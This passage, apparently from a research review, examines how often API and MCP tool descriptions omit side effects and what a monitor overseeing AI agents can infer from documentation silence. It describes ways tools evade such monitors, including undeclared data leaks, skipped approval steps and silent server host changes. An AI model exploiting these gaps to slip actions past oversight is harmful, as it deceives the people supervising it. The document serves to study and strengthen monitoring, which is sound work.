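Research on permissions comes closest to addressing side effects. An Android app needs permission to use certain resources, such as the user's contacts or the Bluetooth connection, and the system checks for that permission when the app calls a method that uses the resource. If the documentation omits the permission, a reader may not learn that the method uses a protected resource.

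Stowaway is a tool that detects Android apps with more permissions than they need. Its developers wanted a list of the calls that check permissions, but the official documentation was too limited to supply one. They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then ran a large set of tests, some generated automatically and some adjusted by hand. The tests identified 1,259 calls with permission checks. The documentation specified the required permission for only 78 methods, and 6 of those entries did not match the test results.

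Part of the gap is to be expected, because at least 428 of the 1,259 calls belong to internal interfaces that app developers are not supposed to use. The documentation also listed some permissions in descriptions of whole classes, without making clear which methods needed them. But even if all 78 documented methods were among the 816 in ordinary API classes, the documentation would have covered fewer than one in ten of them.

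Two of the permissions that ordinary methods checked most often control changes to the phone's settings and to the state of its Wi-Fi. Others, such as the permission to read contacts, concern access to data and need not involve any change. A check also shows only that a method can reach a resource, not what it does there. The figures are therefore evidence that documentation often leaves out what a call accesses, but they don't establish that it often leaves out what the call changes.

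In one of the six errors, the documentation listed a permission that does not exist. Five of the 900 apps studied requested it, presumably because their developers trusted the documentation. In another, the documentation listed the ordinary Bluetooth permission, but the code required the administrator version. A reader who judged how powerful a call was by its documented permission would have underestimated this one.

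The true number of checks was probably higher. According to *PScout* (2012), Stowaway could test only the calls it found, and it executed only 85% of those successfully. *PScout* instead used static analysis to trace which API calls can reach a permission check, including undocumented calls. In *Measuring and Characterizing (Mis)compliance of the Android Permission System*, Barzolevskaia et al. later combined several sources, including the official documentation and the methods that permissions guard, and still found inconsistencies between permissions and calls.

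### Drift

In the 2019 study by Aghajani and colleagues, 39% of the 485 discussions about content involved outdated documentation. In about a fifth of those, the system's behaviour no longer matched its description, usually because a developer had changed the code. The rest included links to old versions, obsolete installation instructions and new features that nobody had described. Developers sometimes had to debate whether to correct the text or the code.

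Software can detect some documentation drift automatically. Tan and colleagues (2022), for example, released a tool that scans GitHub projects for outdated references to code elements, such as a function name that remains in the documentation after the function has been removed from the code. This works because the documentation contains a name that the tool can look up in the code.

A new side effect doesn't leave an outdated name in the documentation. When the weather tool gains analytics, `get_weather` keeps its name and arguments, so a program that looks for outdated names would find nothing wrong. This kind of drift matters most to a monitor, but it is harder to detect than the kind existing tools look for.

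Documentation can also improve. Kechagia and Spinellis found that version 15 of Android's API did not document one of the exceptions thrown by `createScaledBitmap`, a method that resizes images, but version 19 did. A model trained on pages from both versions might draw on either one. Without information about which version an app uses, the monitor could recall the documentation accurately and still give the wrong answer.

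### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These results can't be combined into one figure for how often documentation is wrong or silent, because the studies counted different things and either divided them by different totals or gave only the counts.

| Study | What counts as one case | What the cases come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kechagia and Spinellis | A method with an undocumented exception | 186 Android methods involved in crashes | 69% |
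| Kechagia and colleagues | An undocumented exception that appears in crash data | Undocumented exceptions in Android's code | Almost 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues | A rule that the documentation omits or misstates | Rules about arguments in Java and Android code | 36% to 63% |
| Aghajani and colleagues (2018) | A method whose name, comments and code conflict | About 1.6 million public methods | 2.1% |
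| Aghajani and colleagues (2019) | A discussion of incomplete documentation | 485 discussions of documentation content | 55% |
| Rubio González and Liblit | An instance of an undocumented error code | 42 system calls on 52 file systems | Over 1,700 |
| Zhong and Su | An error such as a broken code name | Documentation of five libraries | Over 1,000 |

Even within one dataset, the omission rate can vary widely depending on which methods are counted. In Android 2.2, the documentation of individual methods left out the required permission for about 94% of the calls that had a permission check, but for only about 6% of all methods, because most methods need no permission. A reader who relied on this documentation to find protected calls would miss about 94% of them. But when a monitor looks at one entry that doesn't mention a permission, the chance that the method requires one is closer to 6%.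 Of the 78 requirements that the documentation did specify, 8% were wrong.

The two studies of exceptions in crashes differ in a similar way. Kechagia and Spinellis counted how many methods involved in crashes had undocumented exceptions, while Kechagia and colleagues counted how many undocumented exceptions appeared in crashes. Most methods involved in crashes could have poor documentation even if most gaps in documentation never cause a crash.

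Counting the same method or omission more than once can also inflate a total. The 1.6 million methods in the study of names include repeats of the same method from different releases of a library, and the latest releases contain only about 57,000. In the Linux study, one line missing from a manual page could produce many instances if dozens of file systems return the same error code. One edit could correct them all, but each could still surprise someone using the affected file system.

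Most of the studies also chose well-known software. Monperrus and colleagues selected libraries backed by large organisations because such libraries often have good documentation. Zhou and colleagues chose the JDK and Android partly for their reputation for good documentation, and suspected that other projects might have similar or worse problems. If they are worse, the published rates are too low for an unfamiliar tool written by one developer, where a monitor depends most on the documentation. Many of the rates are also more than a decade old, and the libraries' developers have had time to correct the defects that researchers reported.

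Finally, each automatic study could find only the kinds of defect its tool checked for. The tool that checks code names would pass the weather tool's description because it contains no wrong names, and the tool that checks rules about arguments would pass it because the city is a valid argument. Static analysis can report behaviour that never occurs in practice, which would make documentation look worse than it is, while tests miss behaviour they don't trigger. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so researchers can't correct for them and compare the results.

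### How little of this research measures side effects

None of these studies measured how many of an operation's changes its documentation mentions. The nearest figures are the 2,680 "get" methods that do more than return a value and the permission checks missing from Android's documentation. The acid-state report is a clear case of documentation that misstated a destructive effect, but a single report can't show how often such errors occur.

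Researchers have practical reasons to study failures instead of side effects. They can find exceptions in Java code by looking for `throw` statements, and they can log Android's permission checks by modifying the common mechanism that handles them. Side effects are harder to find because programs constantly change variables, write files and send messages, and no single kind of statement marks all of these. Researchers also have to decide which changes count, which is hard for changes to things such as logs and caches.

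The text is just as hard to check for side effects. Javadoc has standard tags for arguments and exceptions, so a program can easily find the relevant sentences. It has no standard tag for side effects, so a checker would have to find descriptions of them in ordinary prose. Without a tag, developers also have no reminder to document side effects. They leave out many exceptions despite having a tag for them, so they probably don't record side effects much more reliably.

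However, documentation writers may take more care over an effect that can destroy data than over a rule about null arguments, and the changes they leave out may be mostly trivial. The crash data gives this some support, since about nine in ten undocumented exceptions never appeared in it. So the 61% for rules about arguments and the 94% for permissions are not estimates of the share of harmful side effects that documentation omits. There is strong evidence that documentation often leaves out behaviour present in the code, but for these libraries it is still unknown how often that behaviour is a side effect serious enough to change a monitor's decision.

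A study could directly measure how often documentation is wrong or silent about what an operation changes. Researchers could run a random sample of operations in an isolated environment and record every change to files, databases and network traffic. Readers who had seen only the documentation could then predict the changes, and a separate group could judge which of the changes they missed would have altered a decision to run the operation. This would give a rate per operation and a rate per change. Unlike a plain count of omissions, it would also distinguish minor omissions, such as a temporary file, from serious ones, such as a lost backup.

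## How often tool descriptions for AI agents are wrong or silent

Research on MCP tools comes closer to measuring undocumented side effects than older research on software libraries. Tool descriptions are short, the code for many tools is public, and a language model can read both and judge whether they agree. At least three research groups published such comparisons in 2026. The most detailed is by Shi and colleagues, who treat undeclared side effects as a separate category.

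### How DCIChecker gathers its evidence

Shi and colleagues wrote a program called DCIChecker and ran it on 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. It finds where a server's source code registers tools and collects each tool's name, argument list and description. Python programmers don't have to write a description for the model. If they don't, the MCP software kit uses the function's docstring, a comment they may have written for other programmers. If there is no docstring either, the model gets no description.

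DCIChecker examines each tool's code without running the tool. It collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, along with the project's other functions which that function uses, following calls to a depth of three. It also lists calls that often have side effects, such as network requests, file deletions and commands that start other programs.

A depth of three covers most of a project's own code. Of the calls at that limit, only 4.7% led to more of the project's functions, but 43% led to outside libraries that DCIChecker doesn't read. It can't read the code of remote services either. If the weather tool's forecast provider stored every query, the tool's code would show only an ordinary web request. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study that tests live MCP servers, describes the same limitation of reading source code, which cannot reveal how a particular server is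 configured or behaviour that emerges only when it runs.

A model then reads the description and the code and looks for the seven types of inconsistency. Shi and colleagues used a September 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because a model's verdict can depend on the wording of the question, DCIChecker prompts the model twice, once to look for descriptions that match their code and once to look for descriptions that don't. If both answers carry the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it gives the model both explanations in a third prompt and has it decide, ignoring trivial differences.

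### Asking the same question in opposite directions

The researchers tested each prompt on 400 real tools that they had checked by hand. The descriptions of 197 of them did not match the code.

| What the model was asked | Inconsistent tools found (of 197) | Consistent tools wrongly flagged (of 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description match the code? | 93 (47%) | 4 (2%) |
| Does the description fail to match the code? | 197 (100%) | 53 (26%) |
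| Both questions, then a decision if the answers differ | 192 (97%) | 8 (4%) |

The model was given the code every time. When prompted to confirm a match, it still accepted more than half of the bad descriptions. When prompted to confirm a mismatch, it caught all of them but also flagged about a quarter of the good ones.

This result matters for any plan to correct bad documentation by showing a monitor the code. A monitor that reads a plausible description and is then asked whether the call is acceptable is in much the same position as the model with the first prompt. Newer models may be less easily swayed, and a monitor told to lean towards blocking may behave more like the model with the second prompt. But the result is evidence that access to the code isn't enough if the question encourages agreement.

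The first prompt did much better on artificial mismatches. Shi and colleagues also had a model write 280 inconsistent versions of good tools, with a person choosing the best ones, and the prompt caught 92% of them. Natural mismatches seem subtler, so a benchmark of only artificial ones could greatly overstate how well a monitor would work in use.

### One description in nine

DCIChecker flagged the descriptions of 1,907 tools as inconsistent with their code, or 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a description. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so about one in five of the 19,200 tools had either a flagged description or none.

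The 183 servers with at least three flagged tools made up 8% of servers but accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. Flagged tools on the same server also tended to have the same type of inconsistency, perhaps because their authors had reused a template or writing style. The 11.2% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from any particular server, and one false description on a server is a reason for a monitor to distrust the others.

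Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those with a description. This is the nearest available figure for how often tool descriptions omit side effects, but it is probably too low. Each tool counts only under its main type of problem, although some have several. The prompts also define a change of state as a permanent write by a tool whose description implies that it only reads. A model that followed this definition strictly would not flag a tool whose description says that it updates an order but omits that it also changes the customer's address.

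The most common type, at 35.4%, was overclaimed functionality, where a tool does less than described. This is often just a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard, as with the trading tool that skips the approval step in its description. A monitor might approve an order because, according to the description, a person will make the final decision.

Another tool's description is "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." SQL is a language for reading and changing databases, and the tool's code runs any SQL it receives without checking it and makes the changes permanent. A monitor has some protection here because the query is one of the arguments, so the monitor can see a command to delete records. A third tool's description is "Echo a message as a tool," but its code returns the message with a secret key from the server's settings added. A monitor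 has no such protection in this case because nothing in the description or the arguments indicates that the key will be added.

Shi and colleagues did not grade the flagged tools by severity, so their study does not show how many of the omissions would change a monitor's decision. It also covers only Python servers with available source code, and it counts all tools equally, regardless of how many people use them.

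### How many DCIChecker missed

DCIChecker's reported recall, the share of inconsistent tools that it finds, is 97%. This is too high because the researchers hand-checked equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, 200 of each. In the full data, DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so each inconsistent tool that it missed should count for much more than it does in the sample.

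The error rates from the hand check can be applied to the full data instead:

| DCIChecker's verdict | Tools in the full data | Inconsistent in the hand check | Estimated inconsistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 192 of 200 | 1,831 |
| Passed | 15,123 | 5 of 200 | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

On this estimate, DCIChecker found 1,831 of 2,209 inconsistent tools, a recall of about 83%. The true rate of inconsistent descriptions would be about 13% rather than 11.2%.

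Both figures are uncertain because the estimate of missed tools is based on only five cases. A 95% confidence interval for the share of passed tools that are inconsistent runs from about 1% to 6%. That puts recall between 68% and 92% and the true rate between 12% and 16%. The same correction lowers the 47% for the first prompt to about 40%, assuming this prompt also missed the five tools the full procedure missed.

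Even so, DCIChecker did much better than existing security scanners. Shi and colleagues ran four of them on the hand-checked tools, and the best flagged 50 of the 197 with inconsistent descriptions. The scanners look for vulnerabilities and attacks, and a tool with neither can still do something its description leaves out.

### Project documentation compared with code

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 10,240 servers, more than four times as many, but with a coarser method. Their program, MCPDiff, uses a model to summarise what a server's code does and what its documentation describes. It converts both summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how much of the code's functionality has a close match in the documentation.

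About half of the servers (5,303) matched fully, and another 3,544 matched by at least 80%. The remaining 1,393, or nearly 14%, matched by less than 80%, including 314 that matched by less than 40%. The similarity to DCIChecker's corrected 13% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of individual tools, while Li and colleagues counted servers that leave a substantial part of their functionality undocumented. They also ignored features that the documentation describes but the code lacks, which are the most common type of mismatch in the DCIChecker study.

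Li and colleagues also used different documentation, including files such as the README, the introductory page that people read before they install a program but that a monitor doesn't normally receive. One of their examples is a brokerage server whose documentation leaves out the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. Someone could install it without realising that it can trade, but a monitor asked to approve a call to `submit_order` could guess from the name that the call places an order.

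Another server's documentation describes a read-only connection to GitHub, but its code includes a function, `updateUser`, that changes user information. A third server, a general framework for developers, contains an undocumented function that can stop any process on the machine. These cases are good evidence that a README can be wrong or incomplete about what a server contains, but weaker evidence about individual calls, since a function in the source code is not necessarily a tool that an agent can use.

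Li and colleagues did not report MCPDiff's accuracy. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, their version detected 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-checked sample. This is a demanding test because MCPDiff is designed to ignore overclaims. The rebuilt version may also perform differently from the original.

Popular servers were not more reliable. Among servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity), 14% matched by less than 80%, compared with 26 of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 stars (about 25%). This may be because larger projects have more functions to document. The rate also varied by marketplace, from 11% to 22%.

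### Signs of a poor description

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the text that models receive. They collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and looked for 18 kinds of "smell", a programmer's term for a sign of poor quality that may or may not be an error. A small model, GPT-4o mini, compared the descriptions with the code and classified the problems it found.

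It found 773 cases of missing side effects, 931 of other undeclared behaviour, and 572 where the description included behaviour that the code lacked. Missing side effects outnumbered these overclaims, whereas overclaims were more common in the DCIChecker data. The two studies used different models, categories and collections of servers, so it is unclear which kind of error is more common.

These counts can't be converted into reliable rates. Wang and colleagues divide the number of repeated tool names by the number of servers, but elsewhere they count individual tools, and a server usually has several. The 773 cases make up 7% of the sample if they are servers, but probably a much smaller share if they are tools.

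In a larger group of 3,449 cases, the description gave the wrong meaning for an argument. This could mislead a monitor as badly as a missing side effect. For example, a clean-up tool's description might say that an argument sets the number of backups to keep, when the code uses it as the number to delete. A monitor would read a call with the value 30 as cautious, but the call would delete 30 backups.

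The researchers also tested how descriptions affect a model's choice between tools. In each group of five servers that did the same job, they rewrote one server's descriptions to fix the smells. GPT-4o mini then chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In a separate test, clearly stating what a tool is for raised its chance of selection by 11.6 percentage points, and giving complete information about arguments, results and side effects raised it by 5.9 points.

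An author who wants agents to choose a tool therefore gains most from describing its purpose. The experiment gives no sign that complete descriptions drive users away, but it did not test disclosing an unwelcome side effect on its own, such as the weather tool's reports to an analytics service.

### Accurate descriptions with little in them

A description can pass all of these checks and still give a monitor little information. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular GitHub projects for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Of these descriptions, 65% stated only the tool's basic function, in an average of about 15 tokens (words or parts of words). Another 28% added practical constraints, such as what input the tool needs. Only 7% included any security information, such as limits on access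 or warnings about misuse.

These researchers did not compare the descriptions with code, so a short description in their sample is not evidence of a hidden effect. Fifteen tokens may be enough for a tool that adds two numbers. But the weather tool's description would also fall into the 65%, and a monitor could not tell the two apart by length.

Only one of the 1,856 tools had no description, compared with 11% in the much broader sample that DCIChecker examined. Developers of popular projects almost always fill in the description field, but usually write very little.

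### Missing annotations

Annotations could make up for short descriptions, because they are easy to add and a program can read them without interpreting prose. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026) requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory. About half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total, and 74% of these had at least one annotation.

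One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one annotation falls to 52.8%. Because the census counts every tool equally, this publisher has as much weight as about 4,000 servers of median size, even if few agents use its tools.

Of the annotations, `destructiveHint` bears most directly on impact. It was present on 65.8% of the tools, but most of these were also labeled read-only, which already implies that they can't destroy anything. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive label that added information, and only 3.1% were labeled as potentially destructive. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes the last two figures.

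Some of the other tools are read-only and don't need the label. Trofimov and Novikov did not call the tools or read their code, so the census can't show how many of these there are or whether the existing labels are true. If the weather tool's author had marked it read-only in good faith, the census would have counted it as properly annotated.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's own machine and are available through npm, a directory of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each server once. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed passwords or other credentials, and two were no longer available. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

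None of the 2,766 tools had a serious error in its schema. A broken schema can stop a tool from working, so authors soon find out about it, but a tool with a missing annotation still works.

Every working server that offered tools annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122 servers). A missing annotation therefore reflects the server author's habits more than anything about the particular tool. An application that follows MCP's cautious defaults must treat every tool on those 122 servers as possibly destructive, including plain lookups. This is safe, but it doesn't help a monitor identify the dangerous tools.

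The share of tools with no annotations varies widely between samples:

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers that responded (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same servers without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Randomly chosen local servers that worked (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular GitHub projects (Shi, Fu and colleagues) | 1,856 | 82.5% |

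Afsar also tested a hand-picked set of well-known servers and found that 41.5% of their tools had no annotations, fewer than in the random draw. The figure for popular GitHub projects was much higher, at 82.5%, possibly because the hand-picked set had only 16 working servers, or because the GitHub data is probably about six months older and authors may have added annotations since. About half the servers in each study didn't respond, and they may differ from the rest, a problem that neither random sampling nor a full census solves.

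### Descriptions that change after review

These figures all describe tools at one moment. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used the official registry's version history to study how servers change. By August 2026, the registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses between versions. Kraishan classed 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that a server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

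The most worrying silent change was a move to a different host, which 370 servers (4.2%) had made. An application that had installed one of these servers would connect to a different machine under the same name, and MCP would not notify it. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but the registry gives an application no way to tell a routine move from a hostile takeover.

About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten their registry description. Bharti (2026) explains in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that this description is a summary of the whole server, limited to 100 characters. A monitor reads different text, so the rewrites are weaker evidence of drift than they appear. A rewritten summary may also be more accurate than the old one.

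Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found that only 3.3% of servers had their summary changed within 30 days. This is compatible with Kraishan's much higher figure, which covers up to eleven months and leaves out servers with a single version. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes to registry entries, while three-quarters of servers had none.

A history of silent changes may still be a useful warning. Servers with one had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's automatic scan, though only 56% of a hand-checked sample of the scan's findings were confirmed. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the security problems to careless maintenance, so the changes themselves may not cause any security problems.

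Neither study could track the descriptions of individual tools, because the registry doesn't store them. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected included a tool definition. The owner of a remote server can change a tool's description, its code or both, and the registry will have no record of it. Someone who approved the server last month can't use the registry to look up the descriptions its tools had then.

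An application can keep its own copy of each description and require a new review when the text changes. Bharti recommends such a check for the registry's summaries. It would catch a rewritten description, but not a code change that leaves the description the same. Researchers would have to compare the same tools' code and descriptions repeatedly to find out how often such code changes happen. The studies of drift followed only what the registry records, and the studies that read code compared it with the description only once.

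## What a monitor can infer when the documentation is silent

When a tool's description mentions no side effect, a monitor still has to estimate how likely a particular call is to have one. Omission rates across thousands of tools don't answer that question for a single call. The description's silence is evidence, and its strength depends on how common side effects are and how reliably tool authors mention them.

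### The strength of silence as evidence

Let p be the share of operations that have a consequential side effect, meaning one that could change the monitor's decision. Let m be the chance that the documentation mentions such an effect when it exists. Suppose also that documentation never invents effects. A silent description then belongs either to an operation whose effect the author left out, which happens with probability p(1 − m), or to an operation with no effect to mention, which happens with probability 1 − p. The chance of a hidden effect, given silence, is

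`p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)`

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 operations have a consequential side effect (p = 0.3) and the documentation mentions 80% of those effects (m = 0.8). Then 300 operations have such an effect, and the documentation mentions it for 240. The other 60 are among the 760 operations whose documentation mentions no such effect, so an operation in that group has about an 8% chance of having one. If m is only 0.5, the group contains 850 operations, 150 of which have the effect, and the chance is about 18%. These values are illustrative, and no study has measured either p or m.

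| Chance that documentation mentions an effect (m) | Hidden effect given silence, if p = 0.3 | Hidden effect given silence, if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is Reiter's closed-world assumption. A monitor that treats every undocumented effect as absent behaves as if m were 1. In the top row, silence carries no information, so the estimate stays at p. Real documentation falls between these two cases.

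Logic textbooks often list this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) defend some versions of it as legitimate and describe the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. One example is Bertrand Russell's imagined china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. As Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) explain in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, people on Earth would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence is no reason to change one's mind. This is the case where m is 0 in the formula.

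Peot and Shachter (2013) developed a more general version for programs that diagnose diseases in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*. They call the counterpart of m "reportability", the chance that a patient mentions a symptom that is present. They also allow for patients who mention that a symptom is absent. The equivalent in documentation is a sentence such as "makes no other changes". Harmless tools with that sentence no longer count as silent, so a hidden effect becomes more likely among the tools that still do. With p = 0.3 and m = 0.8, if 16% of the harmless tools had such a sentence, the chance of a hidden effect in a silent tool would rise from about 8% to about 9%.

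### What is known about the inputs

The nearest figure to p comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which used a model to sort 177,436 published tools by what they let an agent do. "Action" tools, which modify something outside the agent, made up 36.0% of the tools and 64.8% of downloads. The share of action tools could be higher or lower than p. An action tool may change only what it is meant to change, while the weather tool, which has a side effect, would probably be classed under "perception", the category for tools that only read data.

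For about 473 of 17,030 tools (2.8%), the main problem flagged by Shi and colleagues' checker was an undeclared side effect. That share roughly corresponds to p(1 − m), so it constrains p and m together more than it constrains either alone. If p were 0.3, m would have to be about 0.91, and if p were 0.05, m would be about 0.44. The count could therefore come from tools that often have side effects but usually declare them, or from tools that rarely have side effects but often leave them undeclared.

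When the documentation doesn't mention an effect, the chance that the tool has it anyway is similar in both cases, at about 4% and 3%. This suggests that the illustrative 8% and 18% are too high for an average tool, but the evidence is weak. The 2.8% figure is too high for this purpose because it includes trivial effects, but it also omits other effects.

An average is also a poor guide to a particular author. With p = 0.3, a silent description leaves a 4% chance of a hidden consequential effect if its author mentions 90% of such effects, and a 28% chance if its author mentions 10%. Peot and Shachter's program can learn how forthcoming a patient is from the number of symptoms the patient reports. A monitor could similarly learn about an author by reading all of a server's descriptions. If several mention files written or messages sent, silence in the next one is stronger evidence that the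 tool has no such effect. If none does, the author may be terse, or the tools may all be harmless.

### Exposure across many tools

Even if few tools have undeclared side effects, an agent that uses many tools may well encounter one. If an undeclared side effect is the main fault in 2.8% of tools, an agent using 50 independently drawn tools has about a 76% chance of encountering at least one such tool (1 − 0.972^50), and would encounter 1.4 on average.

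The 76% is too high for a real agent because people install tools a server at a time. The median server had 8 tools in Afsar's random sample and 11 in Trofimov and Novikov's census, so 50 tools might come from only five or six servers. Faulty descriptions also cluster by server. Shi and colleagues found an average of about 2.5 flagged tools on each server that had any. If undeclared side effects cluster as much, the 473 tools would belong to about 190 of the 2,214 servers, or 9%. An agent connected to six random servers would then have about a 42% chance of using at least one of those 190. The average number of these tools per agent stays about the same, so agents that have any have more of them.

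The 2.8% is too low because it covers only each tool's main fault. Shi and colleagues describe eight real cases in detail, and six involve an undeclared side effect. In five of those six, the tool also does a different job from the one described, as with the trading tool that skips its promised approval step. Such a tool may be counted under functionality instead of side effects. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to correct the rate. If every flagged tool had an undeclared side effect, the rate would reach its upper limit of 11.2%, and an agent with 50 independently drawn tools would almost certainly have at least one such tool.

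The calculation also assumes that every tool is equally likely to be used. Stein's download figures suggest that action tools account for a larger share of use than of published tools. If these tools have more undeclared side effects than tools that only read data, an agent's exposure to such effects is higher than calculated.

### Rates of error and rates of harm

A tool with an undeclared side effect does not necessarily cause harm. Shi and colleagues describe cases ranging from a document reader that leaves an extra file on the disk to an echo tool that reveals a secret key, and each counts as one inconsistent tool. The harm also depends on how often agents call the tool and who sees its output, which can't be determined by comparing code with documentation.

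To limit harm, a monitor needs to estimate the expected loss, which is the sum of each effect's probability times its cost. Suppose, using invented costs, that 470 of the 473 tools each cause a $1 nuisance when an agent uses them and the other three each destroy data worth $100,000. Those three tools account for 99.8% of the expected loss. If developers corrected the other 470 descriptions, the error rate would fall by 99%, but the expected loss would barely change.

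So the overall rate of omissions doesn't by itself show how dangerous they are. The danger depends mostly on how often authors leave out the rare effects that do serious damage, and m for those effects could be very different from the average.

### The case that authors warn of dangers

There is a good argument that m is higher for severe effects. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation normally cooperate, partly by saying as much as their evidence supports. "I have three children" is true of someone with twelve, but listeners conclude that there are only three, because a parent of twelve would have said so. By the same reasoning, a developer whose tool deletes the backups would have mentioned it, so silence in the documentation is good evidence that the backups are safe.

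Peot and Shachter build this convention into their model. If a doctor asks what is wrong and the patient mentions only a rash, the doctor can conclude that the patient probably doesn't have chest pain, since almost anyone would mention that first. In their example, the probability of a heart attack falls from 1% to 0.18%. Silence about the milder symptom is weaker evidence, so if the patient mentions only chest pain, the probability of a rash falls only from 1% to 0.4%. They derive these figures from assumptions about patients rather than from observations.

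Some developers don't behave like these patients, so a description that mentions a small effect, such as a new log file, may not be strong evidence against a large one. The code-saving tool's description mentions the new file but not the change that makes it executable, which matters more for security.

Historians have long debated when a document's silence about an event is evidence that the event did not happen. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, sets out three conditions for this inference, which John Lange collected from handbooks of historical method. There must be a document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author must have been unable to overlook this one.

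A tool description easily meets the condition that a document exists, but it usually fails the condition that the document lists every effect, because developers write descriptions to help a model choose a tool. Whether the developer could have overlooked an effect depends on the effect. A developer who wrote the line that uploads a file knows about the upload, but may not know that a colleague's database trigger sends an email.

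Duncan's other example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog stays silent while someone steals a horse, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that Holmes never rules out that the dog was asleep or that the witnesses didn't notice a bark. Holmes's inference depends on how reliably the dog barks at strangers, just as a monitor's inference depends on m.

Silence becomes stronger evidence after a search. Duncan cites work by Christopher Stephens on this point, and *GroundEval* (2026), a test for AI agents, applies a similar standard. One of its questions is whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" must also have checked the places where the report would be. For a monitor, silence in a tool's one-line description is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the README and API reference are also silent, though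 less so if the author copied all three from the same text.

### Writing for the usual case

The reply to Grice's argument is that authors do say enough for the readers they have in mind, who share their context and want to do the usual thing, but a monitor is not one of those readers. Suppose a tool's description reads "Syncs a folder to the backup drive", and its code deletes anything on the drive that is no longer in the folder. The author may consider the deletion part of what "sync" means. In everyday use the tool removes a few old files, but if an agent runs it on an empty folder, it erases the backup. The author has left out the worst outcome without hiding anything or breaking Grice's convention.

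Authors can leave out even enormous consequences. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in detail without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii.

The limited data on warnings in tool descriptions gives the reply some support. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 7% of tool descriptions and 1.8% of argument descriptions in a sample of popular projects included any security information. These figures are not estimates of m, because many of the tools may have had nothing to warn about. But these tools cover many sensitive tasks, so the shares would probably be higher if developers routinely warned of dangers.

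Tool descriptions may increasingly be written by AI rather than by a person. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and the true share is probably higher because the method detects only labelled traces. A coding agent may describe the code it has just written more thoroughly than a busy developer would, or it may write only a neat sentence about the tool's purpose. Grice's argument depends on the speaker having considered what the listener needs to know, and nobody has tested whether coding agents do this when they write tool descriptions.

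Authors may also stay silent because the truth is unwelcome. Young and colleagues asked 325 people what to conclude when a politician ignores a question about whether a tax reform worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the answer was bad for the politician, especially if the politician was the finance minister and was asked in a parliament where lying was illegal. A developer who wants people to install a tool but doesn't want to lie has a similar reason not to mention that the tool sends reports to an analytics service.

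But the politician's silence was telling because someone had asked. A description field is more like a doctor's "What is bothering you?", because the person answering chooses the topic. A developer who doesn't mention analytics could be evading the subject, or may never have thought it worth mentioning.

Both sides of the debate are right about some effects, so a monitor shouldn't use a single value of m. It can reasonably expect a warning about an effect that the author wrote into the code, that would hurt an ordinary user in ordinary use, and that the user would blame on the tool. Silence about such an effect is fairly good evidence that it doesn't exist. Silence is much weaker evidence when an effect would harm someone other than the user, occur only with unusual inputs, or seem routine to the developer. The weather tool's profile update seems routine, so its absence from the documentation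 should hardly reassure a monitor.

Even if authors usually warn of dangers, the lack of a warning may not justify skipping a check when the potential damage is large. Suppose that one tool in 1,000 can destroy data worth $1 million, that each call to such a tool does so, and that authors mention this 90% of the time. A tool with no warning then still has about a one in 10,000 chance of being destructive, which is an expected loss of $100 per call. If authors mentioned it 99% of the time, the expected loss would be $10, which could still be more than it costs to check what the tool does.

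## What API misuse research adds

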